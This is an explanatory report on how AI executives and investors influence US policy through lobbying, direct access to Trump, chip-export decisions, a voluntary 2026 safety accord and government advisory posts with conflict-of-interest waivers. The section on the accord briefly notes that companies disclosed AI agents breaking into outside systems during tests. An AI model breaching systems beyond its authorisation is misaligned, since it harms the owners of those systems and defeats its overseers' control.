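The European Union records lobbying meetings as well as spending. Companies that want to meet a European commissioner, a member of a commissioner's private office or a director-general must first join the EU's Transparency Register, where they declare their lobbying budget. The Commission then publishes the date, the subject and the organisations present, normally within two weeks. In 2025 it extended this publication requirement to lower-level managers and began publishing minutes.

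Under the European Commission's transparency rules, a formal meeting between Zuckerberg and a commissioner about the EU's AI Act would be listed online with its date and topic. A conversation at a state dinner probably would not, because the rules exclude purely social and spontaneous encounters. The rules also don't cover national leaders, who can change EU laws through their ministers, so an AI founder's call to a prime minister to complain about a draft EU law would not be listed.

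Direct messages have also led to a legal dispute in Brussels. During the pandemic, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, exchanged texts with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, while the EU was negotiating a vaccine contract. *The New York Times* learned of the texts only because von der Leyen mentioned them in an interview. When the newspaper requested them, the Commission said it did not have them. In May 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not given a credible explanation for not having them.

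### What AI companies spend on lobbying

In 2025, the latest full year of US lobbying reports, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, the most of the six leading AI companies and up from about $24 million in 2024. Microsoft spent roughly $10 million in each year, and Google spent somewhat more.

Spending grew much faster at the companies that had only recently begun to lobby:

- OpenAI went from about $1.8 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025.
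- Anthropic went from about $0.7 million to just over $3 million.
- Nvidia went from about $0.6 million to more than $4 million, in the year when export controls threatened its sales in China.

These totals overstate spending on AI because they cover every subject a company lobbies on, which for Meta includes children's safety and privacy. They also omit lobbying of state legislatures, which the Act does not cover, and most spending on think tanks, advertising and public campaigns, which companies need not report. The most important omission here is the executive's own influence. A call from Zuckerberg to Trump costs Meta almost nothing, so it would barely change the total even if the law required Meta to count his time.

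### What researchers have found about lobbying and access

*All the President's Friends* (2020), by Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang, is the closest study of executives' personal access. They matched the visitor logs that the Obama White House released for 2009 to 2015 with the names of executives at about 1,500 large American companies, and found more than 2,000 meetings. Companies' shares rose by about 0.9 per cent more than expected in the roughly ten weeks around a meeting with an important policymaker. After their executives' visits, the companies won more government contracts and were more likely to get regulatory relief.

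A company might get a White House meeting because it is already doing well, or because officials have already decided to help it. Brown and Huang therefore also looked at the 2016 election, whose result surprised investors and suddenly made connections to the Democrats less valuable. When the result came in, shares in companies with access to the Obama administration lost about 0.8 per cent relative to those of similar companies.

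The election test is better evidence that access is valuable, because the companies did not choose the election's timing. It still can't fully separate the effect of access from that of policy, since companies close to Obama may also have been the ones that Democratic policies favoured. The study covers one administration and few companies that sold AI, and the logs left out some sensitive visits. Multiplying 0.9 per cent by Nvidia's market value would therefore not be a sound way to estimate what a meeting with Trump is worth to the company.

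In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi studied lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008 to find out whether lobbyists sell expertise or access to politicians. They used lobbyists' campaign donations to identify which politicians each lobbyist knew, then tracked which subjects the lobbyists worked on after those politicians moved to new committees. Many switched subjects to follow their politician, whereas a lobbyist selling expertise in health policy, for example, would be expected to keep working on health.

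They also found some specialists to whom politicians of both parties listened, so expertise mattered too. But lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, similarly found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office, although their knowledge of policy had not changed.

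AI company leaders have more technical knowledge and better access to officials than most lobbyists do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, can explain what a chip does without help from staff, and he can reach the president directly. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials who side with him have learned something from him or are deferring to his status.

Other studies find that lobbying changes policy much less than its reputation suggests. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Policy on most of the issues did not change during the two-year Congress in which the researchers began following them, and the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage. In AI policy, that advantage helps opponents of new federal laws, who in 2026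 were mostly the leaders who wanted lighter rules.

*In Search of El Dorado* (2013), by Michael Hadani and Douglas Schuler, found that political spending at 943 large companies was associated with lower stock-market performance, except in regulated industries. This may be because struggling firms lobby more, or because managers spend shareholders' money on their own causes. The exception matters for AI because it is becoming a regulated industry.

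Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) reconciles some of these results. She estimated that lobbying on energy bills changed their chances of passing very slightly, but returned more than 130 per cent on average because the bills were worth so much to the companies. The hypothetical $25 million gift in the section on donations illustrates the same effect.

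### Jensen Huang and the chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the limits. In Trump's second term Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied in person to keep the H20 on sale in China and then to sell better chips there. He did not attend Trump's White House dinner in September 2025. *Trump Hosts Zuckerberg, Cook, More at White House Dinner* (Crouse, 2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which sources said he preferred one-on-one meetings.

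| Huang's reported contact | What the government did next |
|---|---|
| 4 April 2025: dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | 9 April: told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence |
| 10 July 2025: meeting with Trump | By 14 July: assured Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences |
| 6 August 2025: meeting with Trump | 8 August: began to issue them |
| October 2025: pressed for sales of a chip from the newer Blackwell generation | 30 October: Trump met Xi Jinping and did not take up the request |
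| 3 December 2025: meeting with Trump | 8 December: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip |

The first row qualifies the other four, because Huang's access did not get him the outcome he wanted for at least three months. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had shelved its plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. The government imposed the restriction that same day, and Nvidia soon warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

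In return for the summer reversal, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and its rival AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging fees for licences. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down.

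In October, objections from three cabinet-level officials stopped Huang from winning approval to sell the Blackwell chip. The *Journal* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick all advised Trump against allowing the sales on national security grounds. Huang had many allies in the industry and at least one in the White House, Sacks, who was still the AI adviser.

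Five weeks later Trump approved the H200, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated to be almost six times as powerful as the H20. The government's share rose to 25 per cent, and the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. On the day of the announcement the Justice Department publicised a case against a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China.

The Commerce Department published the rule on 13 January 2026. It replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences with a case-by-case review, and it set conditions:

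- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.
- Nvidia may send China no more than half the volume of a chip that it sells to American customers.
- Exporters must show that American buyers will not go short.
- Buyers must have procedures to keep the chips from military users.

The government collects its share through a separate 25 per cent tariff, which applies when the chips enter the United States for testing. Later that month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block such sales, so the decision also faced opposition from Trump's own party.

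Huang could reach Trump repeatedly, and three favourable decisions came within five days of a meeting. Trump's remark about the 15 per cent is the best evidence of personal influence, because he described Huang changing a specific number. The five-point reduction saved Nvidia $50 million on every $1 billion of sales. Trump also credited Huang when calling off a federal deployment to San Francisco that October.

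The bigger decision, whether to sell at all, has several other explanations. Lutnick said in July that the H20 licences were part of a deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Sacks argued that keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips was better than leaving the market to Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Trump also likes deals that bring in money. Officials may have arranged the meetings because a decision was near. If so, the short gaps between meeting and decision are weak evidence that the meetings caused the decision.

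Nvidia's registered lobbying also grew at least sixfold that year, so even clear evidence that the company had changed the policy would not show how much was due to Huang and how much to its lobbyists. The same decisions helped AMD, which suggests a change of policy more than a personal favour to Huang.

It is unclear from the case whether this was capture. The sales may have slowed Huawei and served the public, as Sacks argued, or helped China's military and AI companies catch up, as critics argued. They were small at first because China's government discouraged its companies from buying. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and in late February 2026 it said it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 licences.

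### The September 2026 safety accord

In the chip case an executive asked for a decision, but in September 2026 an executive supplied the text. By then Washington was weighing two designs for an AI regulator, both of which industry would have run, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Several companies had also disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

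Mark Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping in the week before the White House lunch of 29 September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to their conversation. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump and circulated a draft, while Huang gathered support among the guests. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that five people confirmed the account to Politico, two of whom said administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

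The evidence for the conversation with Johnson is stronger than the evidence for the May phone calls. Two news organisations reported it separately, each with several sources, and neither Zuckerberg nor Meta denied it. It would not appear in a lobbying report, because a remark over dinner is far below the Act's threshold.

The lunch had 31 guests, according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both companies had signed the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from seven AI companies in July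 2023.

The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it follows its makers' intentions, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into systems.
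2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

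The voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and AI company leaders has no penalties, and it originally had no dates. Trump called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying that the companies would "be policing each other". Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the accord's four layers include no duty to show the results to the government or the public. The accord also provides no supervisor for AI auditors, whereas American accounting firms that audit listed companies answer to a public oversight board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal.

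The board committee is a weak check at some companies. Zuckerberg's voting majority lets him replace Meta's directors, so a committee of them can advise him but would struggle to overrule him. The same committee could have more power at a company with dispersed shareholders.

Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already taken or promised several of the steps. They quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord struck a balance between regulation and room to innovate. Amodei signed, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", so his signature does not mean he thought the accord was enough.

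*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including later signatories, on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores may understate what companies do, since some of their work may not be disclosed.

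The administration added dates to the pledges on 3 December, after its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies. According to the White House wording in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the pledges remain voluntary.

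There is good evidence that Zuckerberg influenced the wording, but less that he influenced the choice of a voluntary scheme. Trump had opposed new safety rules for months, and on the day of the lunch the vice president publicly favoured working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A voluntary pledge was therefore likely whoever drafted it. Zuckerberg may have changed the timing. Within a week or so of the state dinner, Trump had a signed document to point to amid public alarm about rogue AI agents, which may have eased the pressure for either of the two proposed regulators.

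## AI executives and investors in national office and on advisory bodies

Zuckerberg influenced the September accord from outside government. Other AI leaders have taken government posts, where they can write policy, see confidential drafts and instruct agencies. They are also subject to rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest that don't apply to outsiders. How strict those rules are depends on the legal form of the post.

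### The four legal forms

The main rule on conflicts of interest is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It bars people who work for the executive branch from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer. It does not apply to the president or vice president.

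A particular matter can be a contract, a licence, an investigation or a rule aimed at one industry, such as a limit on exports of AI chips. An official who owns AI shares may legally work on broad policy that affects many different groups, such as a plan for economic growth, because it is not a particular matter.

| Role | Financial disclosure | Sale of holdings | Duty to step aside |
|---|---|---|---|
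| Full official | Public report for senior posts, with values in ranges | Not automatic, but common | Yes, under section 208 |
| Special government employee | Usually a confidential report | Not automatic | Yes, under section 208 |
| Advisory committee member, as an expert | Usually a confidential report | Not automatic | Yes, with an exemption for some industry-wide matters |
| Advisory committee member, as an industry representative | None | None | None |
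| Informal adviser | None | None | None |

Full officials whose investments pose a conflict of interest can sell them, step aside from matters that affect them, or get a waiver. An official who ran AI policy at the Pentagon but stepped aside from every AI contract would have little left to do, so ethics officers and senators usually press for a sale. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets the official defer capital gains tax by moving the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. Full officials may not take private pay for their government work.

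**Special government employees** are temporary officials who may keep a private job. Congress created the category in 1962 so that agencies could bring in outside experts. They may work for the government on at most 130 days in any 365. According to a letter from eight members of Congress (Senator Warren's office, 2025), the Office of Government Ethics counts a day if the adviser is paid for it or does more than trivial work. However, an agency only has to estimate the days in good faith beforehand, and an adviser who unexpectedly exceeds the limit keeps the status for the rest of the year.

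A special government employee generally has to disclose their investments publicly only if they work more than 60 days in a senior paid position, so a billionaire who declines a salary can keep theirs confidential.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs advisory committees. A committee needs a charter and a fair balance of viewpoints, and it must normally announce its meetings, hold them in public and publish its records. Members who give their own expert opinion usually serve as special government employees. Members who speak for an industry serve as representatives, and section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest statute, does not cover them, on the theory that everyone knows whose interests they represent.

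**Informal advisers** hold no government post. In 1977 the Justice Department considered whether a friend of the president who often gave him advice was a government employee. It concluded that advice alone did not make him one, but that calling and chairing meetings of agency staff was government work. By that reasoning, a chief executive who phones the president every week to give advice is not a government employee.

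### How a conflict-of-interest waiver works

A waiver is written permission for an official to work on a matter that section 208 would otherwise prohibit. The official must disclose the holding before receiving the waiver, and receive the waiver before starting the work. Whoever was responsible for the official's appointment grants the waiver, so the White House grants waivers to its own staff. That person is supposed to consult the OGE, but the OGE cannot block the waiver.

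Most conflict-of-interest waivers require that an official's holding be "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect their integrity. The test is easier for members of advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

An official working on an industry-wide rule needs no waiver to own up to $25,000 of shares in one affected listed company. Above that level, the person granting the waiver can weigh the holding against the official's total wealth, which favours the very rich. If a holding worth 3.8 per cent of someone's investments is insubstantial, a person with $500,000 invested may keep $19,000 and a person with $1 billion may keep $38 million.

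### Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, by renaming a White House technology unit. His order gave its teams access to agencies' unclassified records and computer systems. Musk led the effort as an unpaid special government employee while he controlled xAI, Tesla and SpaceX. He filed a confidential disclosure report, and the White House published no waiver for him. The press secretary said Musk would excuse himself if a conflict arose, which left him to identify his own conflicts.

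The White House told a court in February that Musk was a senior adviser with no formal authority to make government decisions. But a federal judge in Maryland found in March that he had probably used the powers of an officer who needs Senate confirmation. An appeals court put that ruling on hold ten days later. Musk left on 30 May, one day after the 130-day limit would have expired if he had worked every day since the inauguration.

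DOGE's clearest effect on a regulator of one of Musk's AI products was at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which investigates Tesla's driver-assistance software. The *Financial Times* reported that dismissals in February 2025 removed about 30 of the agency's roughly 800 staff, many of them from a small office that dealt with automated vehicles. The dismissals weakened oversight of a Musk company, but it is unproven that Musk aimed them at that oversight. They look like the result of a conflict of interest, but a more ordinary explanation is that the government was dismissing recent hires everywhere because they had the least job protection, and the office dated only from 2023.

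xAI also gained government business. Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE staff were using a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to analyse government data. If Musk had taken part in that decision he might have broken section 208, but the report did not establish that he had. In July the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. That is weak evidence of favouritism, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling and Musk had fallen out with Trump in public a month earlier.

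### David Sacks

Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, has held a series of roles with different rules.

| Date | Role | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Trump's choice as "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar" | None until the inauguration |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | Special government employee |
| From March 2026 | Co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Advisory committee member |

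The nickname "czar" carried no legal powers. Trump (2024) announced in *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* that Sacks would guide the administration's policy on AI and cryptocurrency and lead the science council.

The transition team seems to have fitted Sacks's post around his investments. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) cites press reports that the team scaled back the role because Sacks did not want to leave Craft Ventures or go through Senate confirmation. Sacks wrote that he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge". Half of a five-day week is two and a half days, the most that the limit allows.

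In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and her colleagues asked how many days David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, had worked, noting that by their count 167 business days had passed since the inauguration. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar, but it did not publish the total, so outsiders could not check it.

### Sacks's waivers

Weiss (*Fortune*, 2025) reported that Sacks and his firm had disposed of more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. He also sold his shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (*The New York Times*, 2025) investigated the investments he kept and reported that he had received two waivers in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. Both waivers described his remaining investments as too small to influence him.

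David Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver of 5 March covered all industry-wide matters. The investigative news outlet The Lever obtained the White House counsel's memo granting it. According to Warren's letter, the private holdings the waiver let him keep made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investments. She could not verify the figure because his disclosure form was confidential.

It would have been awkward for the OGE to object to the waivers. Trump had fired its director a month before the first one, and by May its acting head was Jamieson Greer, who was also the US trade representative. Sacks has said that the OGE approved his waivers, but according to the cryptocurrency waiver, the White House consulted the OGE and made the decision itself.

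The AI holdings were more extensive. According to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Sacks and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Many are probably tiny, and most start-ups fail, so the number gives little indication of their value. But venture investors make most of their money from a few big successes that nobody can predict, so the current value of the holdings is a poor measure of how much an adviser could gain.

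Waivers also do not address the commercial value of an official's title. Loizos (2025) notes in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* that when the AI start-up Vultron announced $22 million in new funding in July 2025, it described Craft Ventures as the firm that the White House AI adviser had co-founded. Vultron expected customers or investors to value the connection, and it could benefit without Sacks doing anything.

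### What Sacks achieved in office

Sacks helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for removing "onerous regulation". He also argued for looser limits on chip exports, including the sales to China that Huang was lobbying for. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Sacks negotiated a deal in May 2025 for the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies. The project is openly critical, but these policies are on the public record.

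Sacks's influence is easiest to see in the executive order of 11 December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, the White House shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the same thing for months, and Trump had already called for a single national standard. Sacks may therefore have had more influence over the order's timing and content than over Trump's position.

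He remained influential after leaving the job. In May 2026, two months after he left, he called Trump to oppose the draft testing order. He was by then co-chair of the science council, but the call was private and outside the council's work, with no public meeting or published minutes. In making it, he was in practice an informal adviser, with fewer duties than in March and apparently as much access. In September, CBS News still called him the "top Trump adviser on AI" in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

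### The President's science council

Presidents have long kept a council of outside scientists, and Trump re-established his through Executive Order 14177, according to The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The council can advise the president and publish reports, but it cannot make rules, spend money or compel anyone to act.

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) gave the first 13 names on 25 March. Eight of them are AI leaders:

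- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, who design AI chips
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, which rents out computing power
- Michael Dell, whose company sells AI servers
- Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist

The others were Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who run nuclear energy companies; Fred Ehrsam, a cryptocurrency investor; David Friedberg, an entrepreneur who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks; and John Martinis, a physicist. The co-chairs are Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Musk and Altman were missing.

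Martinis was the only university scientist on the council. The American Institute of Physics said the membership appeared to be a "striking departure" from the councils of the Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden administrations, though the White House said it would appoint more members, up to a total of 24. *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* (Mervis, 2026) compared the council with Biden's, where two-thirds of the 30 members belonged to the National Academies, the country's leading scientific societies.

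In April 2024, Biden's Department of Homeland Security also gave AI leaders seats on a new 22-member board on AI and critical infrastructure, among them Altman, Amodei, Huang, Su, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The other members included civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. The homeland security secretary said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Zuckerberg and Musk. The board mainly produced a set of voluntary guidelines before the Trump administration disbanded it in January 2025.

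Only Huang and Su sat on both bodies. Each president seems to have chosen AI leaders he was already comfortable with, so a seat may reflect a leader's existing influence as much as it adds to it.

If members of Trump's council serve as special government employees, as members of earlier councils did, section 208 applies to them. An exemption lets committee members discuss industry-wide matters that affect their employer, but it does not cover their shares in that employer. Huang would therefore need a waiver to help the council advise on a chip export rule, but not to help it write a general report on American science.

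### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which later added deadlines to the safety accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists four members: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads it; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal employment policy; and Emil Michael, who is in charge of technology at the Pentagon. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A day later, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton was taking over the White House's AI portfolio.

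According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the Force has no statutory authority or budget. Any power it has comes from its members' other jobs. Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the Force is supposed to work with. He and Clayton are lawyers who did not come from AI companies, so the question of industry influence from inside the Force concerns Kupor and Michael.

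Kupor was the first employee of Andreessen Horowitz and a managing partner there until he joined the government. The Senate confirmed him in July 2025 (Stanford Law School, *Scott Kupor, JD ’96 (BA ’93), Receives Senate Confirmation*). To become a full official, he resigned from the firm, gave up his managing role in 32 of its funds and agreed to forfeit his unvested share of future profits, according to his ethics letter, which Fortune (2025) described. He stayed a passive investor in 38 other funds.

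He made that arrangement for a job in federal personnel policy, where few decisions would change the value of a technology fund. Decisions about AI companies are much more likely to affect the holdings of a venture firm like Andreessen Horowitz. On the Force, section 208 would therefore require him to step aside more often unless he has sold his passive stakes or obtained a waiver. His former partners Andreessen and Horowitz are two of the largest donors to Leading the Future.

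### Emil Michael's xAI shares

Michael, a former chief business officer of Uber, was a small investor in AI and not the head of an AI company, but his case is the best documented. Roston (2026), in *US Defense Official Overseeing AI Reaped Millions Selling xAI Stock*, reconstructed it from ethics filings:

1. In March 2025 Michael declared a stake in xAI worth between $500,000 and $1 million.
2. In May he took office as under secretary of defense for research and engineering, a post that oversees the Pentagon's AI work.
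3. In July the Pentagon chose xAI as one of four AI suppliers.
4. On 18 December the OGE issued him a certificate of divestiture for the shares.
5. On 22 December the Pentagon announced a further agreement with xAI.
6. On 9 January 2026 he sold the shares for between $5 million and $25 million.

The official's xAI stake sold for at least five times its declared value. Most of that gain probably came from the rise in xAI's market valuation, which press reports put at about $50 billion in December 2024 and about $230 billion in January 2026, a nearly fivefold increase. A Pentagon contract worth at most $200 million can account for very little of the gain. Section 208 depends on whether an official took part in a matter that would affect his holding, not on how much he gained. The filings do not show what part this official played in the two xAI agreements.

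Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Roston that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI stock while working on AI. The Pentagon replied that Michael had complied fully with ethics rules and that it had a system of disclosures, sales and screening. The long delay before the sale was legal if screening kept him out of both xAI decisions, but the Pentagon did not answer Roston's detailed questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

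Michael also led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous killing, as Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) and Roston describe. OpenAI took over the contract that Anthropic lost. Gizmodo reported that Michael's filing also listed $2 million to $10 million of stock in Perplexity, an AI search company, and that he had advised Tools for Humanity, another of Altman's companies. None of this shows that money drove the dispute, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was also pushing for wider military use of AI.

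### The argument from expertise

Officials who come from the industry defend these arrangements by saying that few people understand AI well enough to advise on it, and that those who do will not serve if they must give up their careers. Sacks's remark about the cutting edge is a version of this argument. Congress accepted it in 1962, when it created the category of special government employee for that reason. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, wrote during the controversy that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary".

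Their second defense is that they followed advice and lost money by doing so. Sacks said on his podcast that he was not gaining from the job and that it had "actually cost me a lot of money", Michigan Public reported. That could well be true of the shares he sold, because AI company valuations rose steeply afterwards, but it does not show how his decisions affected the investments he kept.

Kathleen Clark, an ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, answered that the documents were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked the objective analysis a waiver needs, and compared them to a pardon in advance. The comparison alone proves little, because every valid waiver permits conduct that would otherwise be a crime. Her objection to their breadth is stronger, because an ordinary waiver covers a defined holding and set of tasks, while the cryptocurrency waiver covered every industry-wide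 matter.

The expertise argument supports hiring people from industry, but it is a much weaker reason for letting them keep their investments, because they would still have their expertise after selling. The main obstacle to divestment is that stakes in start-ups are hard to sell quickly without a large loss. Kupor took a middle course, giving up control and future profits but keeping passive stakes. The argument also fits some appointees better than others, since a venture capitalist's expertise in choosing companies is different from knowing how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities.

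Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment", not his conflicts of interest. If Bannon is right, ethics rules would not have changed much. Sacks believed his own advice and might well have given it to Trump even after selling every share.

### What research finds about firms with friends in office

David Szakonyi's *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (2018) is the most relevant study of people who hold office while keeping a business. It covers 2,703 Russian firms whose directors ran for regional legislatures between 2004 and 2013. Szakonyi compared narrow winners with narrow losers, as Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch did for PAC donations. A narrow win raised a firm's revenue by about 60 per cent and its profitability by about 15 per cent over one term. The firms gained through better access to officials,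 not because banks saw them as safer borrowers.

The size of the effect should not be applied to AI. The Russian firms were mostly ordinary regional businesses, for which one contract could be a large share of revenue, and American courts, journalists and rival companies make favours riskier. The mechanism, access to officials, is more applicable. Musk's DOGE teams worked inside agencies that regulated his companies and bought from them, which is closer access than a regional legislator would usually have.

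*The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and three colleagues, studied how financial firms' shares responded to the news in November 2008 that Timothy Geithner would be Treasury secretary. Shares in firms with ties to him, such as those whose executives had met him often when he ran the New York Federal Reserve, gained about 6 per cent more than expected after the first full day of trading and about 12 per cent more after ten days. They fell when tax problems threatened his confirmation, which makes it less likely that the earlier gains were a coincidence.

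Geithner was a career official who owned no bank, so the gains came from acquaintance alone. However, the study measured what investors expected during a financial crisis, not favours the Treasury delivered. Acemoglu and his colleagues suggest that connections are worth most when officials must decide quickly and with wide discretion. AI policy in 2025 and 2026 was often made this way, through executive orders, case-by-case chip licences and voluntary agreements instead of detailed law. Nobody could repeat the test on OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI after Sacks's appointment, because none of them had publicly traded shares.

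Other American evidence is mixed. Raymond Fisman and colleagues, in *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney* (2012), found that shares in companies linked to Dick Cheney through their boards did not respond to his selection as a candidate, his heart attacks or changes in his chances of winning. The estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser, in *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), found that companies' shares rose when their former staff received Senate-confirmed posts at the Defense Department, and rose more for higher posts. Michael's post is of this kind, and an agency that buys directly from companies has more to offer them than a vice president does.

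The best evidence on conflicts of interest in advisory committees comes from the Food and Drug Administration, whose committees vote on whether to recommend drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, yet only 1 per cent of members stepped aside. Excluding the members with conflicts would have made most votes on specific drugs somewhat less favourable, but would not have reversed any.

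Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) followed about 1,400 members over 15 years. Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

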